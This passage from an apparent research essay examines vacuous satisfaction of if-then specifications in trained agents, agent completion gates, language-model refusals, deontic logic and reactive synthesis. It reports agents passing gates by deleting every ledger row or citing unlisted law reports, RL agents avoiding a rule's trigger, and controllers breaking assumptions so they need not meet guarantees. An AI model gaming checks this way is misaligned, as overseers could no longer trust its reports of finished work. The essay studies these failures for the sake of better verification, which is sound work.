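When the method is applied to G(spill → F cleaned) and the robot fully controls whether it spills, a non-vacuous robot must spill something in at least one run, and a less vacuous robot spills in a wider range of circumstances. A robot could tip over one drink in every run, whatever the customers do, then mop it up and put the mop away for good. Under the method's ordering, no robot ranks above this one, and the careful robot ranks below it. The ordering would suit the warehouse owner, because the parcel robot would have to fetch and deliver at least one parcel in every run. The conjecture is therefore reasonable when the user wants the trigger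 to occur, but it can be wrong when the trigger is a hazard.

### Completion gates for AI agents

The same flaw has appeared in software that manages AI agents. An agent harness is the program around a language model that gives it a task and tools and determines when the task is finished. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Bounded Loops* that the harness should determine this with a gate, a separate check that the agent can't edit, rather than rely on the agent's own report. They call a gate vacuous if it passes when what it should examine is missing or empty.

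One of their own gates had this flaw. The agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting everything. The written instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions. The second condition amounts to "if something is a transaction, it has a category", and the agent controls whether there are any transactions.

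Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, the published series in which court decisions appear. If an invented citation named a series that wasn't on the list, the search found no citation to check and the document passed, without the agent having to remove anything.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous gates in a catalogue of agent tasks that had already passed review and shipped. These gates would accept such a shortcut, but the count doesn't show how many agents took one, and it comes from one team's catalogue. They also found 14 vacuous tests in their own test suite, including three security tests that kept passing after they had disabled the code that registers the agent's tools. Line-by-line review doesn't easily catch the problem because each condition is correct on its own. Commercial model checkers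 routinely test for vacuity, but according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, no equivalent exists for the kinds of gate that most agent harnesses use.

Their remedy is to have the gate first confirm that what it checks exists. The accounts gate now verifies that all the original transactions are still in the ledger. They warn that someone has to judge how much should be there, because a gate that requires too much will reject good work.

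Sometimes the best outcome is for the request never to occur. Suppose a gate requires a written justification for every compiler warning in a program. An agent that fixes the code until no warnings remain passes the gate vacuously, but it does a better job than one that leaves the warnings in place and justifies each of them. If the gate also required at least one warning, it would reject the better program.

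## How often do trained agents avoid the trigger?

A vacuity check classifies one finished policy, so measuring how often training leads to avoidance requires training many agents on the same rule and checking each one. Bacchiani did this on FrozenLake, the grid world with the "act" and "reset" squares. Of 50 agents rewarded only for satisfying their specification, 44 satisfied it without ever triggering its response rule. Under two other rewards, about half of the agents avoided the trigger. All three groups did equally well at the task.

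There is little direct evidence from other agents. For large language models, the closest measurements come from an experiment whose instructions allowed the models to refuse to answer.

### A score for avoidance

The full FrozenLake specification is F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Bacchiani applies the substitution test to individual successful runs, so a run counts as vacuous if the agent never reaches "act".

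The conditional vacuity score extends this test to a whole policy. It is the share of the policy's successful runs that would still have succeeded if the response had been impossible. For a response rule, it combines the two terms of the satisfaction probability:

vacuity score = Pr(no trigger) ÷ [Pr(no trigger) + Pr(trigger occurs, and a response comes at or after the last one)]

Suppose a parcel robot stays parked in 60 of 100 runs, delivers in 30 and loses the parcel in 10. Its score is 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. The score excludes the 10 failures because counting them would let a robot lower its score by losing more parcels. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies its specification.

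A high score may only reflect the map, since every successful agent would score 1 if every path to the goal bypassed "act". Bacchiani therefore also calculates an environmental floor, which is the lowest score a policy can have while satisfying the specification with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0 because the route through "act" and "reset" satisfies the whole specification, so an agent that avoids "act" there had an equally good alternative.

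The last measure, excess, compares each policy's vacuity score with the scores of equally successful policies. Two policies count as equally successful if their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most 0.02 and their task rewards differ by at most 5% of the reward range. A policy's excess is its vacuity score minus the average score of the other equally successful policies.

### What the FrozenLake agents learned

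Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. The first was the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula. Agents received the second only at the end of a run that satisfied the formula. The third added intermediate rewards for progress towards satisfying it.

| Reward in training | Mean excess | 95% interval | Satisfying agents that avoided "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
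| Satisfaction only | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Satisfaction plus intermediate rewards | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

Two of the three counts in the last column are reconstructed. Bacchiani reports that 44 of the 50 agents in the second row had a positive excess. The other two counts follow from the averages if each agent either always or never visits "act" and all 149 satisfying agents form one comparison group. Under these assumptions, an agent that avoids "act" has an excess of 0.36, and one that visits it has an excess of −0.65. With 28, 44 and 24 avoiders, the formula reproduces all three published averages to three decimal places.

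The counts are easier to interpret than the averages. Nearly half of the agents given intermediate rewards (third row) still avoided the trigger. The negative excess in that row means only that they did so less often than the agents they were compared with, not that intermediate rewards fixed the problem.

In the first row, which serves as a baseline, 57% of agents avoided "act" although their reward included nothing about it. Much of the avoidance on this map therefore comes from how easy it is to reach the goal without crossing that square. Rewarding satisfaction alone raised the share to 88%.

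One agent in the first row failed the specification. It earned the same task reward as the others, so it must have reached the goal safely, which means it visited "act" and never reached "reset". The other 21 agents in that row that visited "act" all went on to "reset", although they had no incentive to. Responding therefore seems to have taken almost no extra effort on this map. These agents never trained on the rule, so a low vacuity score doesn't show that an agent learned the response from the rule.

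Bacchiani reran the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with different learning rates and exploration schedules, and with a second learning algorithm. These checks make it unlikely that the difference between the rewards comes from one particular setting, but they don't show that it would appear on another map.

### Taxis, tanks and enemies

The same study covers eight other tasks, and five of them have an if-then rule in their specification.

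| Task | If | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | a maintenance warning comes on | visit location R later | all 15 agents avoided the trigger |
| Water tank | the controller switches mode | stay in the new mode for two more steps | agents trained on the rule switched and complied |
| Grid with bombs | a streak of three bomb contacts occurs | no bomb contact on the next step | 28 of 28 agents with intermediate rewards learned to satisfy the specification, and none of the others did |
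| Grid with a moving enemy | the enemy is near | get far from it later | the same pattern, with 11 of 11 |
| Absent supervisor | the supervisor is absent | no punishment | agents with intermediate rewards always satisfied the specification, and the others did so half the time |

The taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off within 22 steps. Bacchiani trained only five agents with each of three rewards, but none of the 15 triggered the warning. A reward for satisfying the rule can't be the cause, because some of these agents trained on the task reward alone. Bacchiani calls this pattern "invariance" and attributes it to the environment, because every training method gives the same result. The agreement of these agents is weaker evidence than a calculated floor, though, because it doesn't show that an agent would have had to sacrifice anything to trigger the warning.

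The water tank gives the opposite result. Its level must stay within bounds, and the controller's dynamics force it to switch modes to keep the level there. The agents trained on the rule nearly always satisfied the specification, with a vacuity score of 0. They couldn't gain anything by avoiding the trigger, so they learned the response.

The last three rows add no avoidance rates. On the two grids, most agents never learned to satisfy the specification, even though those rewarded only for satisfying it practiced for up to two million episodes. Bacchiani therefore reports these results as learning failures. In the supervisor task, the environment rather than the agent determines whether the supervisor is there.

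Vacuity can also occur without the agent avoiding anything or gaming the task. In an office task, the agent may collect coffee and then mail, or mail and then coffee. Each agent picks one order, so the part of the formula that describes the other order doesn't affect whether the agent satisfies the formula. Each part was vacuous in roughly half of the policies.

### Why the environments are small

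Bacchiani chose small environments so that the measurements, including the satisfaction probability, the vacuity score and the floor, could be exact. Each agent keeps its estimates in a table, with an entry for every combination of situation, time step and action. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, finds the best possible value for each entry, so Bacchiani can check whether an agent has reached an optimum or is still learning.

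In a larger environment, a researcher would have to estimate the satisfaction probability and the vacuity score from sampled runs, with margins of error. The floor would be harder to estimate because it depends on every policy the agent could have learned, including policies that nobody has trained. Bacchiani suggests approximate methods for it but leaves them to future work.

The 88% rate was measured with one reward on one map, so it doesn't estimate how often trained agents avoid triggers in general. An agent with a table learns about each situation separately. A neural network generalizes across situations, so it may learn to respond after fewer attempts, or it may spread an early habit of avoidance more widely. FrozenLake also leaves out the risk and extra effort of responding, so a parcel robot that can drop its load has more reason to avoid the trigger than any agent on this map had.

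### Why deleting the rule and retraining can prove nothing

Deleting or weakening a rule, training the agent again and comparing the results can mislead about whether the rule influenced the agent. Bacchiani proves a theorem that shows why. If every run that satisfies one rule also satisfies a weaker one, then any policy that satisfies the stronger rule with probability 1 is optimal for both.

A policy that always satisfies the stronger rule also always satisfies the weaker one, and no policy can satisfy it more often. The policy is therefore optimal when the agent earns reward only for satisfaction. It remains optimal with intermediate rewards, since adding them leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

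Suppose a researcher deletes the reset clause from the FrozenLake specification. Safe routes to the goal then fall into three kinds:

| Route | Optimal with the clause | Optimal without it |
|---|---|---|
| never visits "act" | yes | yes |
| visits "act", then "reset" | yes | yes |
| visits "act", never "reset" | no | yes |

If an agent takes the first route when it trains with the clause and the second when it trains without it, the clause may not have caused the change. Both routes were optimal both times, so the agent may just have settled on a different one. If the agent takes the first route both times, that doesn't show that the clause had no effect.

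Bacchiani concludes that a difference between two such training runs may be just tie-breaking. This is right for a pair of runs but too strong for a large experiment. The main FrozenLake result compares two rewards with the same optimal policies. One reward produced 44 avoiders and the other 24, and Bacchiani treats the difference as an effect of the reward. By the same reasoning, if 50 agents trained with the clause differed systematically in behavior from 50 trained without it, the clause would have affected how the learner breaks ties. The theorem rules out conclusions based only on which policies are optimal, and it makes small comparisons unreliable.

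A more basic problem is that editing a formula often fails to isolate one part of it. To weaken G(act → F reset), a researcher can replace "act" with "false" or "reset" with "true". Either way the implication always holds, so both edits produce the same specification, which Bacchiani calls a collision. Retraining on that specification can't show whether the trigger or the response mattered.

To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani checked 173 published task specifications (149 from a system called DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines). These contain 4,526 parts that a researcher might edit. The check flagged 3,482 parts for collisions and 1,297 because the whole specification depends on them, as FrozenLake's does on reaching the goal. Some parts had both problems, and only 631 (14%) passed. The audit measures how often the retraining experiment would be badly designed. It involved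 no training, so it can't show how often agents avoid triggers.

Bacchiani then ran an experiment to which the theorem doesn't apply. Fifty FrozenLake agents trained on a specification that required a visit to "act", and another 50 trained on one that forbade it. No run can satisfy both, so no policy is perfect for both. Every agent learned to satisfy its own specification. A statistical measure of how differently the two groups moved around the map was 0.618, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 0.026.

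The experiment confirms that the method can detect an influence. It was an easy test because the two specifications required opposite behaviour, and it doesn't show how much the reset clause influenced the agents in the main experiment.

### Evidence from other agents

Bacchiani's audit appears to be the only study so far that measures how often trained reinforcement learning agents satisfy a response rule by avoiding its trigger. Earlier methods could have detected this avoidance. In *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024) labelled a rule "inactive" rather than "satisfied" until something triggered it. They tracked the rule G(key → F open_door) as an agent learned to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest.

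In 25 runs after 20 rounds of training, the agent never reached the key in 4, took the key and opened the door in 1, and took the key without opening the door in 20. The rule therefore held in 5 runs, 4 of them vacuously, which gives a vacuity score of 0.8.

The agent wasn't avoiding the key, however, since collecting it earned 50 points. In those four runs it evidently failed to reach the key. By round 40 it completed the sequence in 11 of 25 runs. A half-trained agent's score can reflect both avoidance and lack of skill, which is another reason to check that training has finished, as Bacchiani did.

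### Language models that decline to answer

The nearest evidence for large models comes from *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which checks the actions of language-model agents against temporal-logic rules. In one experiment, three models that could list folders and read files answered questions about where a function or class is defined in a public software project. The rule was that any name in the answer, such as that of a file or function, must appear in something the model had read.

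This rule requires the model to read before it answers, but a model can avoid the trigger in the same way. The rule requires reading only when the answer names something, so a model can satisfy it by answering "I don't know" without reading anything.

Elkoussy and Perez compared an ordinary prompt with a strict one, which told the models to state only what they had read. They then counted how many of the rule-satisfying answers under the strict prompt were refusals:

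| Model | Runs that satisfied the rule | Refusals among them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.7% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.1% | 71.4% |

The two high percentages in the last column represent few runs. Each model had about 320 runs under the strict prompt, so the figures correspond to roughly 28, 11 and 30 refusals. The largest model usually broke the rule by naming things it hadn't read. When it satisfied the rule, it nearly always did so by refusing.

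The strict prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer, and it called refusal "a valid and preferred answer" in that case, so the refusals also weren't a loophole that the models discovered. The models hadn't been trained on the rule either. The experiment shows that refusals can raise a compliance rate, but not that training teaches large models to refuse in order to comply.

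The models also differed in how hard they tried before saying "I don't know". Under the strict prompt, Qwen3.5-397B read about seven more files per question than before, and its share of correct answers rose by 10 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B read almost no extra files, and its share of correct answers barely changed. A user would probably accept "I don't know" more readily from Qwen than from Gemma, although the two refusals count the same under the rule.

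Elkoussy and Perez also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to follow multi-step procedures. They note that a model rewarded for compliance alone could learn to produce empty or nearly empty action sequences. Their experiment doesn't test this, because half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution.

Elkoussy and Perez also report the opposite result on a task with nested loops. The untrained model produced short action sequences that skipped the loop and scored 0.956 for compliance, which they call a near-vacuous pass. After training, the model attempted the whole loop and got it wrong, and its compliance fell to 0.560. The result comes from only seven test cases, but it shows that a compliance score can fall because an agent has started to attempt the task.

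### Should designers prefer the agent that triggers the rule?

When two policies are equally successful, Bacchiani advises engineers to inspect them before deployment and to "prefer or retrain toward the policy that exercises the clause", because the other policy hasn't shown how it behaves when the clause matters.

The advice suits the warehouse owner, who wants parcels picked up. It works badly for the enemy grid's rule, "if the enemy is near, eventually get far from it". Suppose two agents complete the task without a collision, but one keeps its distance throughout and the other lets the enemy come close and then escapes. The first has a vacuity score of 1 and the second 0, so following the advice would mean preferring the second. The advice works even worse for the bomb rule, which an agent can trigger only by making contact with bombs three times in a row.

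When outcomes are random, the definition of "equally successful" adds to the problem, because policies count as equal if their satisfaction probabilities are within 0.02 of each other. An agent that approaches the enemy and fails to get away in 1 run out of 100 would therefore count as equal to one that never approaches it, and the advice would still favour the first.

Bacchiani doesn't apply the advice to these grids, where the results were about learning failures. But the advice includes no exception for triggers that the designer would rather avoid, and the vacuity score can't be used to create one.

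Bacchiani also recommends tests that force the trigger to occur. An engineer can start the cautious agent next to the enemy and see whether it escapes. It may well fail, because an agent that always kept its distance has had little practice at escaping. The engineer can then start some training episodes with the enemy already near, which gives the agent that practice without giving it a reason to approach the enemy when it starts far away.

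## Can the formula say whether avoidance was intended?

A designer who wants to avoid the trigger and one who wants it to occur can write the same formula, so the formula can't show whether a robot that prevents the trigger has done what its designer intended. Only one premise of this argument is open to serious dispute.

### One formula, two designers

The labels differ in the parcel and spill examples, but avoidance can be welcome in one case and unwelcome in another even when the labels are the same. Suppose a robot controls the side door of an archive, where every opening lets in damp air that harms the papers. The archivist trains the robot under G(door_open → F door_closed). The robot learns to keep the door shut, and the archivist is pleased. Later, a shop replaces the archive. The shopkeeper doesn't want the door left open overnight, so she retrains the robot under the same rule.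 The robot again learns to keep the door shut, and customers can't get in.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. A formula determines only which traces pass and which fail.
2. Two designers can write the same formula although one dreads the trigger and the other wants it to occur and get its response.
3. A trace without the trigger then passes for both designers. It is hazard avoidance for the first and gaming for the second.
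4. A test that examines only the formula and the trace has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same result in both. It must be wrong about one of them.

The first premise is true by definition. *A semantics for obligations* (Gabbay and Schlechta, 2008) treats single obligations in the same way, as satisfied in some situations and not in any others. It uses a separate relation, "better", to compare situations. The third and fourth steps follow from the first two. It doesn't help to give the test the robot's whole policy, its satisfaction probability or its vacuity score, because these can also be the same for the archivist and the shopkeeper.

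A test can still often be right about what a designer intended if most designers want the same thing. Vacuity checks worked well in hardware design because engineers nearly always wanted requests to arrive.

The remaining premise, the second, is a claim about what designers want and what they write. Most objections to the argument are objections to this premise.

### The outcome ranking

What the formula leaves out is the designer's outcome ranking, the order of preference among "no trigger", "trigger with response" and "trigger without response". Anyone who sincerely writes a response rule prefers the second outcome to the third. That leaves five possible places for "no trigger":

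| Where "no trigger" ranks | Example | Avoiding the trigger is |
|---|---|---|
| above "trigger with response" | a café robot must clean up any spill | hazard avoidance |
| level with "trigger with response" | a robot must put back any chair it moves | harmless |
| between the other two | a warehouse robot must deliver any parcel it picks up | gaming |
| level with "trigger without response" | a pharmacy robot must deliver any medicine it picks up | gaming |
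| below "trigger without response" | a rescue drone must recover any float it drops to a swimmer | gaming |

The owner of the chairs doesn't care whether the robot moves a chair and returns it or goes around it. Avoidance in this case is neither hazard avoidance nor gaming, because the trigger isn't unwanted and the owner has no reason to object. The pharmacy's patient needs the medicine today and is equally badly off whether it is on the shelf or stuck on the robot. In the last row, a drone that never drops a float obeys its rule even if a swimmer drowns.

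The formula's tie between "no trigger" and "trigger with response" matches only the ranking of the owner of the chairs.

An order of preference is enough if the robot can bring about any of the three outcomes with certainty. If deliveries can fail, the strength of the preferences also matters. Suppose a warehouse owner values a delivery at 1, an idle robot at 0 and a lost parcel at −30. A robot that delivers 95% of its parcels and loses the rest has an average value of 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 per attempt, so the owner should want it to stay parked, despite preferring deliveries to idleness. The owner therefore has to supply numerical values, as in the payoff tables used in reactive synthesis.

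### The same gap in the logic of obligation

In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed an influential account of conditional duties in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It ranks possible worlds, the different ways things could turn out, from better to worse. Parent (2021) explains in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* that "d is obligatory given p" is true when d holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Logicians call this a dyadic obligation because it relates two conditions.

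To check such an obligation, we set aside every world without p, find the best of those that remain, and see whether d holds in them. The first step removes the "no trigger" worlds, so their place in the ranking can't affect the result. "Delivery is obligatory given a pick-up" and "cleaning is obligatory given a spill" are both true, and so are the corresponding obligations in the other rows of the table. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) uses a simpler definition, on which q is obligatory given p if "p and q" is preferable to "p and not q". It notes that this makes neither p nor q obligatory. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) uses a related logic for self-driving cars, and it also evaluates conditional obligations by comparing only the futures in which the condition holds.

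The temporal formula is satisfied when no trigger occurs, whereas the dyadic obligation leaves that case unassessed. The dyadic obligation therefore suits the rescue drone better, but it doesn't imply that the drone should have dropped the float.

Roderick Chisholm's well-known 1963 puzzle contains both a wanted trigger and an unwanted one. A man ought to go to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In Parent's model, the best world is the one where he goes and tells them, and the worst is the one where he tells them and stays at home. The two worlds where he doesn't tell them rank in between.

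The two conditional duties have the same form, and a man can comply with either by making its condition false. If he stays at home and keeps quiet, he complies with "if you go, tell them" because he never goes, much like the parked parcel robot. Setting off is enough to comply with "if you don't go, don't tell them", much as the cleaning robot complies by never spilling. We can tell the neglectful man from the helpful one only because Chisholm also included an unconditional duty to go.

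### Contrary-to-duty rules

The rule for the man who stays at home is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that the condition in such a rule is itself forbidden, as in "if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". A starker example, first published in 1974, appears in Lewis's *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (2000). You ought not to be robbed, but given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. Lewis calls the worlds in which help follows the robbery "the best of a bad lot".

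Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, illustrate the structure with rules for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

An inland owner with a white fence complies with the second rule but still violates the first, and must pay any fine for that violation. The ranking is therefore "no fence", then "white fence", then "fence of another colour", which is the café owner's ranking with fences in place of spills. The third rule, by contrast, is an exception to the first, so an owner by the sea who puts up a fence hasn't violated the first rule.

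The second rule alone would not show any of this, because a village that wanted a white fence round every cottage could adopt it too. The first rule adds that the trigger is itself a violation.

Hansson did intend his conditional obligations for such cases. Prakken and Sergot quote his description of them as "secondary, reparational obligations", which apply after someone has violated a primary one. But his truth condition doesn't require p to be a violation, and Chisholm's "if he goes, he ought to tell them" also meets it. Other logicians later used the same framework for ordinary duties with exceptions. Logicians thus disagreed about what the formula was for, and they couldn't settle the question from the formula alone.

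### Why one formula can't hold the whole ranking

If the café owner adds the missing statement to the specification, making it G(¬spill) ∧ G(spill → F cleaned), the cleaning requirement has no effect. Any run without a spill already satisfies the second part, so the whole specification is equivalent to G(¬spill). Once a drink spills, the run has failed whether or not the robot cleans it up, so a robot that optimizes only for satisfying the specification has no reason to clean.

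Expressing the café owner's three-level ranking requires at least two formulas, each with its own reward or penalty, because a single formula sorts traces into only two groups.

Restraining bolts make this possible. A restraining bolt is a set of temporal formulas, each with its own reward, that developers add to an agent's existing task. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the technique in 2019 and named it after the devices that keep droids obedient in Star Wars. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that the original version mishandles conditional rules, and then adapted it to social and legal norms in their 2024 paper *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*.

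In the original version, the agent gets the extra reward at every step at which its run so far satisfies the formula. Neufeld and colleagues prove that, with a conditional rule, the agent gets this reward at every step while the trigger stays false. The agent can therefore collect more reward by prolonging the run, and in their experiments agents got stuck in cycles.

In one example, a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market, but a rule forbids taking wood from trees. Each resource is worth 50 points when the merchant collects it and 100 when it reaches the market, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. The bolt gives r points per step of compliance. The merchant can obey the rule and sell only ore, break it and sell both, or linger in a bandit area until the run ends with a 50-point penalty. Selling only ore beats breaking the rule only if r is above 103.1,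 and beats lingering only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r makes the merchant both obey the rule and do its job.

Their remedy is to penalise violations and give no reward for compliance. The merchant then gains nothing by lingering. But "no trigger" and "trigger with response" now both score 0, so the penalty alone still doesn't show which the designer prefers.

A second penalty does. In a set of norms that Neufeld and colleagues call "pacifist", the merchant should stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it there, it should hand over its goods rather than fight. Entering costs 5 points and failing to hand over the goods costs 120. For one step in a dangerous area, the penalties add up like this:

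| Outcome | For entering | For keeping the goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| enters, is attacked and hands over the goods | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| enters, is attacked and keeps the goods | −5 | −120 | −125 |

The totals rank the outcomes, with "no trigger" at the top. If the designers had wanted the merchant to enter, they could have replaced the penalty of 5 with a reward of 5. The totals would then be 0, 5 and −115, and staying out would rank second. The penalty for breaking the response rule would be 120 in both cases.

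The trained merchant behaved as the ranking requires. Neufeld and colleagues set up the map so that the merchant had to cross one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It could have collected more resources by entering a second dangerous area, but it stayed out. It did so only because the penalty applied again each time. With a single penalty for the whole run, entering the second area would have added no further penalty.

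This is one small game, and the researchers found suitable penalties by trial and error. A later version computes the penalties from an explicit ranking of the norms. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) reports that the same team tested this version on an agent that had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline taking priority. The agent crossed a dangerous area once, because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start, and avoided such areas after that. In both versions, the agent learns to act on a ranking that people have written down, and it cannot work out that ranking from the response rule.

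### Can the rest of the specification reveal the ranking?

Few designers write a response rule alone, and the other clauses or the task reward sometimes show whether they intended the agent to avoid the trigger. For example, a designer might also require the agent to keep visiting the trigger region. But this evidence exists only if the designer thought to add such a clause.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found a duty missing when they formalised a set of safety rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. They express one rule, that right-of-way is given, not taken, as a duty on each car not to proceed unless it has been granted right-of-way. If no car grants it, every car complies and traffic comes to a standstill. They therefore add a duty on the cars as a group to give right-of-way to somebody. Even then, the car that receives it could stay where it is without breaking either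 rule, since only its mission gives it a reason to move.

Task rewards can mislead someone about what the designers wanted. Without any norms, Neufeld and colleagues' merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and fight its way through the dangerous areas. Someone who inferred the ranking from the task reward would conclude that the designers wanted the merchant to go there, which is the opposite of what the pacifist norms require. People often add norms because the task reward leaves something out.

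Other clauses can mislead too. The philosopher John Horty showed this with two rules of etiquette, which Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, takes as a starting point. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. On Hansson's account, these two rules imply that you ought not to be served asparagus:

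1. In the best worlds of all, nobody eats with their fingers.
2. In the best worlds with asparagus, people do eat with their fingers.
3. If one of the best worlds of all contained asparagus, it would also be one of the best worlds with asparagus, so people in it both would and would not eat with their fingers.
4. So none of the best worlds contains asparagus.

The same thing happens in temporal logic. Suppose the warehouse owner writes "never enter the loading bay" and "if you pick up a parcel, eventually take it into the loading bay". The owner means the second rule as an exception to the first, but the robot can satisfy both rules as written only by never picking up a parcel.

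Parent repairs the asparagus case by not counting the general rule as violated when someone follows a more specific rule that overrides it. Eating asparagus with your fingers then ranks equally with eating something else without using your fingers. This removes the false prohibition, but the tie is only a default, because a host who spent the afternoon preparing asparagus would prefer that the guests eat some.

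Parent also needs to tell exceptions from contrary-to-duty rules, and does so by checking whether the trigger of the specific rule already breaks the general one. Being served asparagus doesn't break "don't eat with your fingers", so a rule that allows fingers for asparagus is an exception. Putting up a fence does break "there must be no fence", so a rule about what to do if there is a fence is contrary-to-duty. The check uses only the rules themselves and works when another rule forbids the trigger. The café owner has only one rule, so the check can't be applied.

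### Can the names reveal it?

A person who reads G(spill → F cleaned) knows that spills are bad, and a language model would probably guess the same, because both know about cafés. If the owner renamed "spill" to "event 7", the same traces would satisfy the formula, but neither reader could guess that the event was bad.

Names are useful evidence, and clear ones make mistakes easier to catch. But many triggers have names that are neither good nor bad. Most people who put up a fence want one, yet the inland cottage rules forbid fences and the seaside rule allows them. The door robot's label was "door_open" for both the archivist and the shopkeeper. In Bacchiani's grid world, the trigger is named "act".

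### Does a conditional command tell you to leave the trigger alone?

Someone might answer that in ordinary language the grammar makes the designer's intent plain. Parsons (2015), in *Imperative conditionals*, discusses the command "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine!" The soldiers are to fit their attack to the weather rather than change the weather, and Parsons thinks this would remain true even if they had a machine that controlled it. On this view, an agent that complies by controlling whether the trigger occurs has misunderstood the command.

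Parsons's other example shows why this doesn't settle the matter. "Run if you see the tiger!" and "See the tiger only if you run!" have the same compliance conditions if we read "if" as material implication. But Parsons hears the first as a command to fit your running to what you see, which leaves what you see up to you. You may then keep well away from tigers, and whoever gave the command would probably welcome that. The grammar concerns what to do once the trigger occurs, not whether the speaker hopes it will occur.

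Parsons also discusses Michael Dummett's comparison of a conditional command to a sealed envelope marked "to be opened in the event that the weather is fine". If the weather is bad, the envelope stays shut and no order comes into force, so the soldiers who received it have neither obeyed nor disobeyed. That verdict describes the parked parcel robot better than "satisfied" does, and it resembles the "inactive" label that Brindise and colleagues gave to untriggered rules. But it applies equally to the cleaning robot that never spills. Adding this third verdict therefore distinguishes avoiding the trigger from responding to it, but doesn't distinguish the parcel robot's kind of avoidance from the cleaning robot's.

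### Wouldn't a competent designer have written "never"?

One objection is that a café owner who wants to prevent spills would write G(¬spill), so a designer who writes a response rule instead must be willing to see the trigger occur. On this view, any agent that avoids the trigger is suspect.

Many hazards are impossible to rule out. Suppose customers knock over a drink in 30% of runs, whatever the robot does. Under "never spill", the robot can satisfy its specification in at most 70% of runs, and in the others it gains nothing by cleaning up. The robot can always satisfy the response rule, and after a spill it must mop the floor to do so. An owner who has to choose a single formula therefore has good reason to choose the response rule, however much they dislike spills.

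People write fallback rules for the same reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of us neglect our primary duties from time to time, and that what we do then still matters. Sometimes a rule is broken through no fault of our own. The AIhub article gives the example of a car that must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer, the car should slow down to leave more space in front. Drivers can't stop others from tailgating, so the 10-metre rule isn't enough on its own.

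A careful designer who can use more than one formula would write both rules and give each its own penalty, as in the merchant's case. A "never spill" rule in the specification is good evidence that the owner wants to avoid spills. If the rule is missing, the owner may want spills, may not mind them, or may have left the rule out because no robot could follow it.

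## What if the request belongs to someone else?

Some triggers belong to another person or machine that is entitled to decide whether to raise them. Suppose a repair firm trains an agent to run its service desk under the rule "if a customer reports a fault, eventually fix it". The desk gets no reports in a month when every machine works, and none in a month when nobody can get through on the phone. Customers would rank the first month above a prompt repair and the second well below it, but both count as "no trigger" under the formula. So the outcome ranking needs more than one place for "no trigger", depending on whether the customers could have made a report.

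### Promises with a condition attached

Researchers have studied this problem closely in reactive synthesis, the method behind the arbiters. The designer supplies guarantees that the controller must meet and assumptions about its environment, which is everything outside the controller, including people and other machines. Synthesis software then looks for a controller that satisfies "if the environment meets the assumptions, the controller meets the guarantees".

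This is material implication again, but the "if" part covers a whole run rather than a single request. If an assumption fails anywhere in the run, the specification doesn't require the controller to do anything, even respond to requests it has already received.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) compares such a controller to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player is injured during the match. The coach can work hard to win, or can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

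Their technical example is a system that must grant every request. The designer assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests and never repeats one before it is granted. Suppose the system never grants anything. After the first request, the environment can either repeat the request, which breaks the second assumption, or make no more requests, which breaks the first. Either way, the "if" part of the specification is false, so the system has met the specification.

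The parked parcel robot obeys its response rule, but this system receives a request and ignores it, violating "if there is a request, eventually grant it". It still satisfies its specification as a whole, because that rule is a guarantee that must hold only if the assumptions do, and the system's own inaction has made an assumption fail.

Some synthesis tools use a stricter reading of the implication, under which the system must keep its step-by-step guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. Withholding a grant then fails if the grant is due at the next step, because the system is the first to break a rule. It still works if the grant is due "eventually", because there is no particular step at which the system has definitely broken its guarantee.

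Bloem and colleagues accept that a designer may intend such behaviour when the environment is an adversary. For example, a bank that models a burglar as its environment would want a controller that makes the burglar's plans fail. Bloem and colleagues object to the behaviour when the environment consists of other components that are supposed to work.

### Two payoff tables

The disagreement is about how to rank four outcomes, and Bloem and colleagues write down both rankings:

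| Guarantees | Assumptions | Standard payoff | Cooperative payoff |
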